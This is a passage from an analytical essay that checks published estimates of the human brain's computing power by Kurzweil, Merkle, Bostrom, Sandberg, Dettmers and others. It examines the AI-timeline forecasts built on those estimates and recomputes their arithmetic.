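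Kurzweil gave a still lower figure in a June 2024 radio interview, Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024). He said he had "figured we needed about a trillion calculations per second" to match what people can do, and had expected to get there in 2029. A trillion (10^12) is a hundredth of the figure in the book he was promoting. He may have misspoken, or he may have meant a trillion per dollar, since he was describing a graph in those units. That would be 10^15 for $1,000.

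### What a thousand dollars buys

Kurzweil's graph plots the best price-performance available from 1939 to 2023, in calculations per second per dollar, adjusted for inflation. The 1939 value is 0.000007. In the interview he gave the latest value as 135 billion and the total improvement as 75-quadrillionfold, but 135 billion divided by 0.000007 is only about 19 quadrillion. Elsewhere in 2024 he gave the latest value as half a trillion, which makes the improvement about 71-quadrillionfold. That is close enough to 75, given how roughly he rounded the 1939 value.

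The threshold of 10^14 is within reach of $1,000 on either figure. At 135 billion per dollar, $1,000 buys 1.35 × 10^14 calculations per second, and at half a trillion it buys 5 × 10^14. With the sixteen-month doubling time from his 2024 book, it is possible to work out when $1,000 reaches each of the thresholds he has used:

| Threshold | Year, starting from 135 billion per dollar in 2023 | Year, starting from half a trillion |
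|---|---|---|
| 10^12 (2024 interview) | 2014 | 2011 |
| 10^14 (2024 book) | 2022 | 2020 |
| 10^16 (2005 book) | 2031 | 2029 |
| 2 × 10^16 (1992 and 1999) | 2033 | 2030 |
| 10^19 (copying a person, 2005) | 2045 | 2042 |

In 2005 Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of a human brain by about 2020. His projections showed $1,000 buying 10^16 operations per second in 2025, but he chose the earlier date because he expected two shortcuts. Specialised chips could improve price-performance a thousandfold, and using idle computers over the internet could add another factor of 100 to 1,000.

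That forecast was about a decade too early by the threshold he was using at the time, but right or nearly right by his 2024 threshold. The specialised chips did arrive, but they cannot close the gap, because the 2024 graph already includes them. According to the blog reviewer, the graph's last two points are Google's tensor processing units, which are built for AI. Customers can rent these chips but not buy them, so the price per chip has to be estimated. An error of a factor of two in that estimate would be enough to move 1.35 × 10^14 below the threshold.

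Growth since 2005 has been fast, but slower than Kurzweil forecast. He estimated that personal computers performed more than 10^9 calculations per second in 2005 and expected them to reach 10^16 in 2025, an improvement of up to ten million times in 20 years. That requires a doubling about every 10 months. The actual doubling time has been about 16 months since 2005, and has averaged about 18 months since 1939.

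He had also expected the pace to keep increasing. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes his earlier claim that there is "exponential growth in the rate of exponential growth". On a graph like his, where each step up the scale multiplies the value by ten, steady doubling gives a straight line and ever-faster doubling gives an upward curve. In the 2024 interview he called the line "absolutely straight" and offered this as evidence that he was on schedule, which may be fair for 2029 but is a serious problem for 2045.

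### How he reached 2045

AI Impacts reconstructed the argument for 2045 from the 2005 book. With the details of the arithmetic filled in, it goes like this:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10^17 calculations per second.
2. The world was spending more than $100 billion a year on computing in 2005, and will spend $1 trillion a year by 2030.
3. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so the computers made in one year will perform 10^26 calculations per second. If specialised chips and idle machines raise what $1,000 buys to 10^20, the total will be 10^29.
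4. Ten billion human brains at 10^16 each also perform 10^26.
5. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 on its own. A year's spending will then buy 10^35, a billion times the power of all human brains.

Kurzweil chose 2045 because he judged that computing power a billion times that of all human brains would transform human life profoundly. By his figures, that much computing power would cost $1 trillion, while $1,000 would buy the equivalent of all human brains. The article on the book at Knowledge (XXG) mistakenly gives $1,000 as the price of the larger amount, which overstates his forecast a billionfold.

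AI Impacts found it unclear why a billion should be the right multiple. If the computers produced each year in the early 2030s are together as powerful as all of humanity, that already sounds disruptive enough. Kurzweil answered that machines merely equal to humanity would not yet expand intelligence profoundly, but this is a reason to wait for some larger multiple and doesn't explain why it should be a billion. AI Impacts also noted that he compares one year's production of computers with the total stock of human brains. He should use the total stock of computers instead, although the error is small if computers last only a few years.

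The growth rate in the last step is a bigger weakness. Going from 10^17 in the early 2030s to 10^26 in the mid-2040s takes 30 doublings in about 14 years, or one every five or six months. Starting from the more generous 10^20 still requires a doubling every eight or nine months. Elsewhere in the same book, Kurzweil projects that $1,000 of computing will exceed the power of all human brains by 2050, so his projections do not consistently point to 2045.

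The first step of Kurzweil's argument has held up better than the last. If price-performance keeps doubling every 16 months, $1,000 will buy between 1.5 × 10^16 and 5 × 10^16 calculations per second in 2032, a seventh to a half of what he forecast. At that rate, it will not buy 10^26 until 2073 at the earliest. Using 10^14 for each brain cuts the computing power needed to match humanity by a factor of 100, and a trillion dollars a year would then buy a billion times that reduced amount between about 2064 and 2067. Spending ten times as much would bring the date forward by only four or five years. Rerunning the 2005 argument with 2024 figures therefore puts the Singularity about 20 years later than Kurzweil does.

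Kurzweil has kept the date of 2045 but now predicts a smaller increase in intelligence by then. In the 2024 book, he expects connections between the brain and computers in the cloud to extend human minds "many millions-fold" by 2045. If price-performance doubles every 16 months, as on his curve, the computing power of a million brains at 10^14 operations per second each would cost between about $2,200 and $8,000 in 2045. At 10^16 each, it would cost a hundred times as much. The lower threshold and the smaller multiple together keep the hardware affordable, but price-performance does not show whether anyone will be able to connect it to a brain.

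### Where 2029 comes from

Kurzweil arrived at his date for human-level AI separately. In 2005 he expected the hardware to cost $1,000 by about 2020 and thought the software would take roughly a decade longer, so he expected computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. He said, "The hardware computational capacity is necessary but not sufficient." In his 1992 column he had likewise written that a neural network's organisation mattered at least as much as its capacity, and that the network would still have to learn, which takes people a couple of decades.

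"Necessary" does not describe his threshold very well. He picked 10^16 because it was safely above the estimates he drew from three brain regions, not because less would fail. If 10^14 might also be enough, as he allowed in the same book, the hardware could be ready well before the date he gave.

Kurzweil based the decade for software on his expectation that researchers would learn how the brain works and copy its methods. According to AI Impacts, he argued that scanners were doubling their resolution every year, that databases of scans and models were doubling in size about every year, and that working models of brain regions followed soon after the data. AI Impacts objected that this argument makes progress sound fast without measuring it in years, so it cannot show that the software would be ready by any particular date.

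In the 2024 interview he explained 2029 differently. He said he had based most of his predictions on the price graph, and that 2029 was when computing would reach the required speed. This account includes no decade for software, and it conflicts with his 2005 statement that the hardware was due in 2020.

Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 has also grown. In 1999 he predicted that a computer would pass a Turing test. In 2024 he said he had predicted both that and a computer able to do anything a human can. He treats these as nearly the same, because a program that could pass a demanding test would have to hide abilities far beyond any person's, such as solving any maths problem instantly. But holding a convincing conversation by text is a narrower skill than doing everything people do, and a machine could plausibly manage it first.

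### The argument with Allen and Greaves

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves criticized the software half of the forecast in "The Singularity Isn't Near", an *MIT Technology Review* article from October 2011. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that to get the software, researchers must understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. They said detailed understanding by 2045 would require a massive acceleration of science, because researchers had barely begun.

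Allen and Greaves did not expect that acceleration, because of what they called the "complexity brake". They argued that the more closely scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons, so understanding it is "getting harder as we learn more". If they were right, each discovery would leave more to explain, and faster computers would not produce the software on Kurzweil's schedule.

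Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read the book whose title he was parodying. He wrote that Allen had cited only a 2001 essay and had not dealt with the book's arguments. In one of those arguments, which bears on the complexity brake, Kurzweil held that a program can do the job of a brain region without reproducing every neuron in it, and that much of the brain is repetitive. The cerebellum, for instance, repeats one basic wiring pattern billions of times. If he is right, engineers can ignore most of the variation among neurons.

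Kurzweil's evidence that understanding of the brain was growing exponentially is weaker. Scanner resolution and database size measure how much data neuroscientists have, and that data could double even if the complexity brake is real, since more data could reveal more variation. AI Impacts concluded that settling the question would require better measures of progress in neuroscience and a clearer idea of how much that progress matters for AI.

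In his 2024 book, Kurzweil attributes the recent advances in AI to neural networks with many layers, which learn from examples and only loosely resemble the brain. He recalls that in 1964 Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early one-layer network called the Perceptron, told him that adding layers would overcome its failures. Rosenblatt had not tried this, and he died in 1971. Networks with many layers needed more computing power and training data than anyone could practically supply until the mid-2010s. By Kurzweil's count, computing became about 2.8 billion times cheaper between 1969 and 2016.

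AI researchers made systems that write essays and pass bar exams without first working out how brains do such things, which is a problem for Allen and Greaves's argument. They took the third route, building from scratch, and the complexity of the brain did not slow them down much. This history is also a problem for Kurzweil's 2005 reasoning, though he was closer to the truth about the pace of progress than about its cause. He had set aside a decade for reverse-engineering the brain, but the software came mostly from running an old idea on much more hardware.

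### Why the dates did not move

Lowering the threshold from 10^16 to 10^14 operations per second removes 6.6 doublings, which at 16 months each should bring the hardware date forward by about nine years. On the old threshold, Kurzweil's 2005 forecast of a $1,000 computer matching the brain by 2020 was running nine to eleven years late. He may have lowered the figure for good reasons, such as the lower firing rates that Carlsmith reports, but the change also almost cancelled the delay.

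In 2005 Kurzweil defended his dates by arguing that they did not depend on precise estimates of the brain's computing power. If his figure were a thousand times too low, he wrote, the Singularity would come only about eight years later. An error of a factor of a million would delay it by about 15 years, and a factor of a billion by about 21. The principle is sound, but these delays assume that computing power doubles every eight to ten months. At his 2024 rate, they become 13, 27 and 40 years, so an error of a factor of a million would move the Singularity from 2045 to 2072.

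Another reason the 2029 date has stayed fixed is that the forecast allowed ten years for software. Kurzweil never derived that number from anything he could measure, so it could offset almost any error in the hardware date. In the 2024 interview he said he saw no reason to change the prediction, even though he thought human-level AI would probably come sooner than 2029.

Kurzweil's record of predictions does not settle how much to trust his dates. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that he put his own accuracy at 86 percent in 2010 and that some independent estimates were much lower. A better test will come from his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, under rules that Kurzweil considers much harder than the usual ones. A win would show that the date was right, but not which of his figures, if any, is the power of a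 brain, because he has given 2029 alongside 2 × 10^16, 10^16 and 10^14 calculations per second.

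## Counting synapses and measuring energy: Merkle and Bostrom

Kurzweil's multiplication of neurons, connections and firing rates is a mechanistic estimate: it starts from the brain's signals and works out how much arithmetic a computer would need to reproduce them. The general formula has three inputs:

operations per second = synapses × average spikes per second × operations per spike

The average covers all neurons, including those that rarely fire. The last input is the number of operations a computer performs each time a spike reaches a synapse. In the simplest model, one operation is enough because the computer only adds the strength of that synapse to a running total for the receiving neuron. A model that also tracks how the effect of each spike builds up and fades needs more.

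Defensible inputs can give answers a thousand times apart:

| Input | Low case | High case | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 2 × 10^14 | 10^15 | 5 |
| Average spikes per second | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Operations per spike | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Operations per second | 10^14 | 10^17 | 1,000 |

The number of operations per spike accounts for two of the three orders of magnitude between the results. It is also the input neuroscientists cannot simply measure, because it depends on how much of what happens at a synapse matters for thinking. The low case matches Moravec's 10^14, but this only weakly supports his figure because equally reasonable inputs give 10^16 or 10^17.

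The early estimates were high for a different reason. They used only a few operations per spike but a much higher firing rate than neurons actually have.

### Merkle's energy budget

In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), Merkle looked for a method that did not require a firing rate. He divided the brain's power by the energy of one basic step in its signalling. This gave him a third estimate, alongside those from synapses (10^16 operations per second) and from the retina (10^12 to 10^14).

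The step he chose was a spike travelling one millimetre. Many nerve fibres have an insulating sheath with a gap about every millimetre, and the spike jumps from gap to gap. The fibre's membrane stores electric charge, as a capacitor does. A spike discharges it, and the cell then has to spend energy recharging it. By Merkle's figures, one small gap and the insulated stretch beside it have a capacitance of 9 × 10^-13 farads, and the voltage driving the discharge is 0.11 volts. The stored energy is half the capacitance times the voltage squared:

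½ × 9 × 10^-13 × 0.11² ≈ 5 × 10^-15 joules

Merkle put the brain's power at 25 watts and rounded it down to 10, since much of the energy isn't used for computing. At 5 × 10^-15 joules per step, 10 watts allows 2 × 10^15 steps per second. He meant this as an upper limit, because thicker fibres and fibres without a sheath use more energy per millimetre.

Merkle needed the distance between synapses to turn steps into synaptic operations. Textbooks did not normally give it, so he inferred it from the speed of vision. A person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds, and each synapse delays a signal by about one millisecond, so the signal can cross at most 100 synapses. In that time it probably travels about 100 millimetres, from the eye to slightly beyond the back of the brain. That makes one synapse per millimetre, so each step counts as one synaptic operation and the limit is 2 × 10^15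 operations per second. From his three methods together, Merkle concluded that the brain's raw power was between 10^13 and 10^16 operations per second.

Merkle's conversion counts the synapses along a single route, but a spike travels down every branch of a nerve fibre. According to Lennie (2003), *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, the average neuron in the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has 100 millimetres of fibre within the cortex and 17,500 synapses along it, or 175 synapses per millimetre.

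Merkle also left out the energy spent at the synapse, and this omission nearly cancels the first. In Lennie's budget, 52 percent of a spike's energy goes to currents in the receiving neurons and 33 percent to travel along the fibre. The whole spike uses about 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, the chemical that cells use as fuel. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (Georgiev, Kolev and colleagues, 2020) puts the usable energy of one ATP molecule at 0.4 electronvolts. Dividing the spike's total energy among 17,500 synapses gives about 9 × 10^-15 joules each, less than twice Merkle's 5 × 10^-15. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) reports Karlheinz Meier's estimate of 10^-14 joules per synaptic transmission.

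Merkle's power figure was much further off. By Lennie's estimate, pumping ions back after spikes takes only 13 percent of the cortex's energy, or roughly 0.4 watts. At 9 × 10^-15 joules each, that is enough for about 5 × 10^13 synaptic operations per second in the cortex. Merkle's limit for the whole brain still holds, but it is 40 times higher.

### Bostrom's two thresholds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a synapse count as the upper end of a forecast. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence*, multiplied four numbers:

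10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10^17

Bostrom wrote the result as 10^17 operations per second. The last input, five bits per signal, is an amount of information, and he counted each bit as one operation without explaining why. A computer might need only one operation to handle a five-bit signal, or it might need dozens.

Bostrom thought the true value could not be much higher than this but might be much lower, because the brain seems highly redundant. Large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise. He took Moravec's 10^14 as the lower end. He saw no reason to think the retina was more redundant than the cortex and suspected it was less so, since detecting edges is a simple task that evolution has had ample opportunity to optimise.

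He then projected forward from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second:

| Threshold | Date if power doubles every 12 months | Every 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 2004 | 2008 |
| 10^17 | 2015 | 2024 |

The second row fits his unrounded figure better. Starting from 1.5 × 10^12, a machine reaches 10^17 in about 2014 or 2022, and 2.5 × 10^17 in about 2015 or 2024.

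These dates are for the best supercomputers. Bostrom expected AI researchers to get comparable machines up to ten years later, and his "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would need fifteen years to learn enough about the brain to supply the software. In a postscript of October 2005, he noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, which passed the lower threshold within the period he had predicted. In 2008 he added that he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 percent. By superintelligence he meant an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

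The two thresholds apply to different ways of building the machine. The figure of 10^14 depends on Moravec's efficient programs for groups of neurons, and Bostrom warned that researchers might be unable to write these until they had built a whole artificial brain neuron by neuron. In that case the first human-level AI would need roughly the higher figure, and the lower one would apply only to later, optimised versions. Moravec's estimate from the retina does not settle this, because researchers understood the cortex far less well than the retina.

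Bostrom also considered whether his count was too low, since tracking the timing of signals to one millisecond instead of ten would multiply it by ten. He did not raise it because his other inputs seemed too high, and this was true of at least the firing rate.

### What the measurements allow

Researchers have counted synapses fairly directly. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) reports an average of 164 trillion in the neocortex, which makes up nearly all of the human cortex. The researchers studied the brains of five young men after death. They sampled tissue from each region of the neocortex, counted synapses under an electron microscope and multiplied their density by the region's volume. *Aging and the human neocortex* (2003) gives about 150 trillion.

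Other published synapse counts for the cortex range from 60 trillion to 360 trillion. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* takes the lower figure from a 1998 textbook, and the higher one appears in BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cortex*. The higher figure deserves less trust because it depends on 29,800 synapses per neuron, a number that, according to the BioNumbers entry, does not appear in the paper cited for it.

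AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* estimates that the neocortex has between a third and most of the brain's synapses. If the neocortex has 1.64 × 10^14, the whole brain has up to about 5 × 10^14. Bostrom's count was at the top of that range. Merkle's 10^15 is closer to a figure that AI Impacts quotes for a three-year-old, whose brain has more synapses than an adult's.

Firing rates are harder to measure, since nobody can record from every neuron at once. Lennie worked out what the cortex could afford:

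1. Brain scans show how much glucose the cortex burns, which is enough to make about 3.4 × 10^21 ATP molecules per minute.
2. About half of this powers the pumps that keep sodium and potassium ions on the correct sides of cell membranes. Researchers estimated that share by blocking the pumps with a drug and seeing how far energy use fell.
3. Cells need most of the pumps' energy even at rest, which leaves about 3.9 × 10^20 molecules per minute for spikes.
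4. Reversing the ion movements of one spike takes about 2.2 billion molecules, and the cortex has about 19 billion neurons.

Dividing the available energy by the energy used per spike gives an average of 0.16 spikes per second, or one spike every six seconds. This result is sensitive to the third step, because the energy left for spikes is a small difference between two large numbers. If resting cells used 10 percent less energy than Lennie assumed, the energy for spikes would rise by a third. Even when he chose extreme values that all favoured more spiking, the average reached only 0.94 spikes per second.

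Direct recordings give higher rates. BioNumbers' *Mean action potential firing rates of cortical neurons in freely moving rats* lists averages of 1.5 to 4 spikes per second. But electrodes tend to miss silent neurons, and AI Impacts estimates that about 90 percent of neurons are too quiet to be detected, which would inflate the recorded average roughly tenfold. A rat's cortex can also sustain more spikes than a human's. Each spike in the human cortex uses 3.3 times as much energy as one in a rat's, and a gram of human cortex uses only a third as much glucose. AI Impacts settled on 0.1 to 2 spikes per second for the human brain as a whole.

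The rates of 100 to 200 spikes a second in early estimates are realistic for a busy neuron. Lennie reports that single neurons in monkeys fire up to 100 times a second, at least briefly, while the animal performs a task. But if neurons across the whole cortex averaged 100 spikes a second, the cortex would need 79 times its normal energy. Even an average of 13 would take more energy than the entire body uses.

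Replacing the assumed rates with one spike per second, and leaving everything else alone, brings the early counts down sharply:

| Estimate | Assumed spikes per second | Original result | Result at one spike per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10 | 10^16 | 10^15 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 100 | 2.5 × 10^17 | 2.5 × 10^15 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 200 | 2 × 10^16 | 10^14 |

At the growth rates Bostrom assumed, supercomputers would pass his corrected threshold between about 2009 and 2014, six to ten years earlier than he calculated. The firing rate is known to within a factor of about ten, so the main remaining disagreement is over the number of operations per spike.

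### The limit from heat

Physics also provides a ceiling that does not depend on how neurons work. Erasing a bit means forcing a memory cell into a set state whatever it held before, so that nobody can recover the old value. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that this must release a minimum amount of heat, equal to kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, the minimum is:

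1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit

A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Sandberg gives a limit of 1.6 × 10^22, but he used 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit, less than half the correct value.

The equivalent limit in FLOP/s depends on how many bits each FLOP erases, which is not fixed. At one bit per FLOP, it would be 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) assumes that each operation on 64-bit numbers erases 128 bits, which would lower the limit to about 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s. On that assumption, the preprint also finds that the brain's computing and communication use only 1.26 times the theoretical minimum energy. At one bit per operation, the brain would use about 160 times the minimum. As *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) points out, the limit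 does not apply to steps that lose no information, so a computer built to run reversibly could in principle do arithmetic while erasing very little.

Also, a process that erases few bits may still take a lot of computation to imitate. The planets erase almost no bits as they orbit the Sun, yet a computer needs many FLOPs to predict their positions. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith thought it unlikely that matching the brain would take more FLOP/s than the heat limit suggests, but he did not consider the argument conclusive.

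The ceiling may also be far above anything the brain does. Sandberg cites a simple neuron model in which each spike loses about one bit of information. If 100 billion neurons each fire once a second, the brain loses 10^11 bits per second, about eleven orders of magnitude below what its power supply would allow. Georgiev and colleagues argue instead that the cortex performs 1.2 × 10^21 logical operations per second, close to the limit. They get this figure by counting the movements of single protons inside the proteins that let ions through cell membranes. This is speculative, and even if the protons do move this way, a program would need to reproduce only the movements that affect what the neuron does.

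### Using heat to forecast AI

Writing on the blog *Pre-History of an Encounter* in 2026, Villarreal used the heat limit to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. He divided two published ceilings, 2 × 10^22 and 10^23 logical operations per second, by 409, his estimate of the logical operations in one FLOP. This gave 5 × 10^19 and 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. He then extended the trend in supercomputer speeds and concluded that the fastest machines would reach these thresholds in 2031 and 2033.

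Both ceilings are too high. The lower one is Sandberg's, rounded up, and is about three times the correct value. The higher one, from de Castro's *The thermodynamic cost of fast thought* (2012), is roughly 1 divided by Boltzmann's constant. De Castro did not calculate it from the brain's power, and added that the real number would depend on the power of the particular brain. Erasing 10^23 bits per second would release at least 300 watts, fifteen times what a brain uses.

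The figure of 409 is no more reliable. Villarreal got it by counting the logic gates in a circuit that adds two 32-bit whole numbers, but adding floating-point numbers takes extra steps to line up their digits. He had previously used 200,000 logical operations per FLOP, the ratio he found in a data-centre graphics processor. Switching to 409 raised his threshold almost 500-fold, a delay of about 13 years at 18 months per doubling, though the choice between the two ratios does not depend on any fact about the brain.

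His supporting evidence is an estimate of 7 × 10^19 FLOP/s from linguistics, in *structural estimates of human computation*. He assumed that a person knows 100,000 signs, such as words, and that understanding each new one involves the square of the number of possible pairs among them. The result grows with the fourth power of the number of signs, so assuming 50,000 signs instead would reduce the estimate to a sixteenth. Its agreement with the heat estimate could easily be luck.

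Villarreal described his thresholds as guesses at an upper bound, so they do not show that human-level AI needs that much computing power. His date for ordinary AI hardware, about 2077, also conflicts with his dates for supercomputers. He put ordinary hardware four orders of magnitude, or 13 doublings, behind the top supercomputers. His supercomputer dates imply a doubling every year or so, and at that rate ordinary hardware would reach the threshold in the 2040s.

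The physicist Lawrence Krauss also based his forecast on energy and got a much later date. According to Sandberg, Krauss wrote in 2015 that a computer matching the human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, and that computers would take about 120 years to match the brain's 10 watts. Using the average energy per operation at the time, Sandberg calculated that Krauss must have assumed about 4 × 10^20 operations per second, more than most estimates of the brain. He said that choosing a number of operations and then calculating the energy they need "will give you any answer you want". A graphics processor of the time, the Titan X, used about 4 × 10^-11 joules per FLOP. At that efficiency, 10^14 FLOP/s takes 4 kilowatts and 10^17 takes 4 megawatts.

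## How the figure grows when neurons are simulated in detail

Estimates based on synapse counts assume that a neuron only adds up its inputs and fires when the total is high enough. Real neurons do more than this, and simulating the rest takes many more operations per second. How many more depends on which details matter, and neuroscientists do not know that yet.

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), which grew out of a May 2007 workshop in Oxford, estimates the computing power needed to model a brain in increasing detail. To copy a particular brain, engineers would scan it, turn the scan into a model and run the model on a computer. They would need a list of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part responds to the others, but they would not have to understand how the brain produces thought.

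### The levels of the 2008 roadmap

The report describes eleven levels of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom gave no computing requirement for levels 1 and 2, which represent whole brain regions or their functions, or for level 11, which adds quantum effects. For the other eight, they multiplied the number of things the model tracks by the operations per update and the updates per second. They then estimated when $1 million would buy enough computing power, using one price trend for ordinary computers and another for supercomputers.

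| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Year, ordinary computers | Year, supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4 | Spiking neurons and their synapses | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | Voltages and currents within each neuron | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 |
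| 7 | Proteins and gene activity | 10^26 | 2093 | 2048 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10^27 | 2100 | 2052 |
| 9 | Locations of protein complexes | 10^30 | 2119 | 2063 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 10^43 | 2201 | 2111 |

The supercomputer dates are too early for a budget of $1 million. They start from Roadrunner, which passed 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008 but cost about $100 million. At the same price per operation, $1 million bought a hundredth of that computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that supercomputer price-performance grows tenfold every 3.7 years, so the dates in that column should be about seven years later.

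Level 4 has the same 10^15 synapses as Merkle's count but needs 100 times as many operations per second, because the model updates every synapse 1,000 times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived. At 10 operations per update, this makes 10^19 FLOP/s, so the 10^18 in the report looks like a mistake. A program that did the same work only when a spike arrived would need about 10^16 FLOP/s if neurons averaged one spike per second.

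At level 5, the model divides each neuron into about 10,000 compartments and calculates how current flows through each one. The main estimate assumes 10,000 steps a second with 1,000 operations per step, or ten million operations per second for each compartment. An appendix to the same report assumes only 1,200 operations per second for each compartment and gets 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s for the same number of compartments. Two calculations at the same level of detail can therefore differ by a factor of more than 8,000.

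In an informal poll that Sandberg and Bostrom took at the workshop, most participants thought an emulation would need a level between 4 and 6. Those levels require 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s, which the ordinary-computer trend reaches between 2042 and 2087. Two participants thought a less detailed model would be enough, and two thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9. AI Impacts (2015) found published estimates as high as 10^28 FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom attribute an estimate of that size to Tuszynski, who treated protein units in a neuron's internal scaffolding as bits that switch in nanoseconds.

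All of this assumes that a model of the brain can ignore everything below some level of detail. A program that imitates an old computer can do this, since it has to track the bits in the computer's memory but not the currents in its circuits. In a turbulent fluid, however, tiny disturbances grow and change the whole flow, so a model can't leave them out. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if the brain were like a turbulent fluid in this respect.

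A less detailed model needs less computing power, but writing it requires knowing what the omitted parts do. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore expected, as Bostrom had in 1998, that the earliest emulations might need more detail than later ones.

### Dettmers's argument for 10^21

Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, made perhaps the strongest case for a high figure in a 2015 blog post. He argued that Kurzweil's estimate, which multiplies the numbers of neurons and connections by firing rates, leaves out the computing inside neurons. A neuron receives most of its inputs on branching fibres called dendrites. These can produce their own spikes, which do not always make the whole neuron fire. Dettmers relied on 2013 experiments indicating that such spikes help neurons in the visual system respond to an object's orientation.

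His calculation went as follows:

1. Treat each neuron as a small convolutional network, the kind of artificial neural network then standard for recognising images. It slides a filter, which is a grid of numbers, across its input. At each position it multiplies the input values by the numbers in the filter and adds up the results.
2. Set the size of the filter from the shape of the neuron. Granule cells, tiny neurons that make up 50 billion of the brain's 86 billion, have about 4 dendrites with 3 branches each. Over 5 time steps, that makes a filter of 60 numbers. Purkinje cells, the most elaborate neurons in the cerebellum, have about 1,000 dendrites with 10 branches each, which makes 50,000.
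3. Count the inputs. A granule cell has about 15 and a Purkinje cell about 100,000, again over 5 time steps.
4. Add up the operations for the whole brain. Dettmers's total was 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

He chose five time steps because people usually take 80 to 200 milliseconds to recognise an object consciously, which is about 2.4 to 6 frames of video.

Purkinje cells seem to account for nearly all of the total, although there are only about 100 million of them. Suppose each one multiplies every one of its 500,000 input values by every one of the 50,000 numbers in its filter, and does this 200 times a second, the firing rate Dettmers quotes for an average neuron. Together they would perform 5 × 10^20 multiplications per second, or 10^21 operations counting additions. The same calculation for all 50 billion granule cells gives less than 10^17.

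The estimate therefore depends heavily on how a program would imitate one unusual kind of cell, which accounts for about 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons. Applying the full filter to every input takes a lot of computation. A better program could probably skip most of the multiplications, because a signal that arrives on one branch mainly affects that branch and its neighbours. Dettmers also wrote that the cerebellum carries out almost all of the brain's computation, while the cortex performs almost all of its important functions. If that is right, a machine might perform most of those functions with a small part of his total.

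Dettmers considered 10^21 a lower bound. He left out the electrical signals that travel back from the cell body into the dendrites, which he thought could nearly double the figure. He also left out the activity of proteins and genes, and the glial cells that surround neurons. But this bound applies only to a program that imitates neurons in the way he describes, and a simpler imitation might behave just as well.

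One of Dettmers's readers, dirk bruere, pointed out in the comments that the limit from heat leaves little room for a higher number. If each operation erases one bit, Dettmers's supposed minimum is already a seventh of the maximum for a 20-watt brain, and if each erases 128 bits, it is about 20 times the maximum. This does not refute Dettmers, because imitating a brain could take more operations than the limit allows the brain itself to perform.

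For his forecast, Dettmers started from the Chinese supercomputer Tianhe-2, which reached 5.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s on a benchmark meant to resemble practical work. Getting from there to his threshold would take 21 doublings. Supercomputers would reach it in 2037 if their power doubles about once a year, in 2053 if it doubles every 1.8 years, and in 2078 if it doubles every three years, the rate at which he said network connections were improving. He thought the later dates were more realistic, and because he believed the true threshold was even higher, he considered a singularity unlikely this century.

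### Imitating one neuron

A 2021 experiment by Beniaguev and colleagues seemed to support figures as high as Dettmers's. They trained an artificial neural network to copy a detailed computer model of a layer 5 pyramidal neuron, a large cell in the cortex. The network had to predict the model's output spikes to the nearest millisecond from the spikes arriving across the model's dendrites. Doing this well required a network with several layers. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) reports that it had millions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

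Earlier researchers had used much simpler networks. The review *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes how Poirazi and Mel predicted a pyramidal neuron's output in 2003 with a network of two layers. One layer stood for the dendrites and the other for the cell body, which determines whether the neuron fires. But studies of that period tried to predict only a neuron's average firing rate. At least some of the growth from two layers to several came from predicting the timing of each spike, and the brain's abilities may or may not depend on timing that exact.

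Real neurons can do more than add up their inputs. Many synapses have NMDA receptors, proteins that can give several inputs arriving close together a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. According to *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a modelled human neuron from the upper layers of the cortex can produce about 25 NMDA spikes at once in different parts of its dendrites, compared with 14 for a rat neuron. The review also describes a dendrite that responds to either of two inputs alone but not to both together. A single standard artificial neuron, which only adds up its inputs and applies a threshold, cannot do this.

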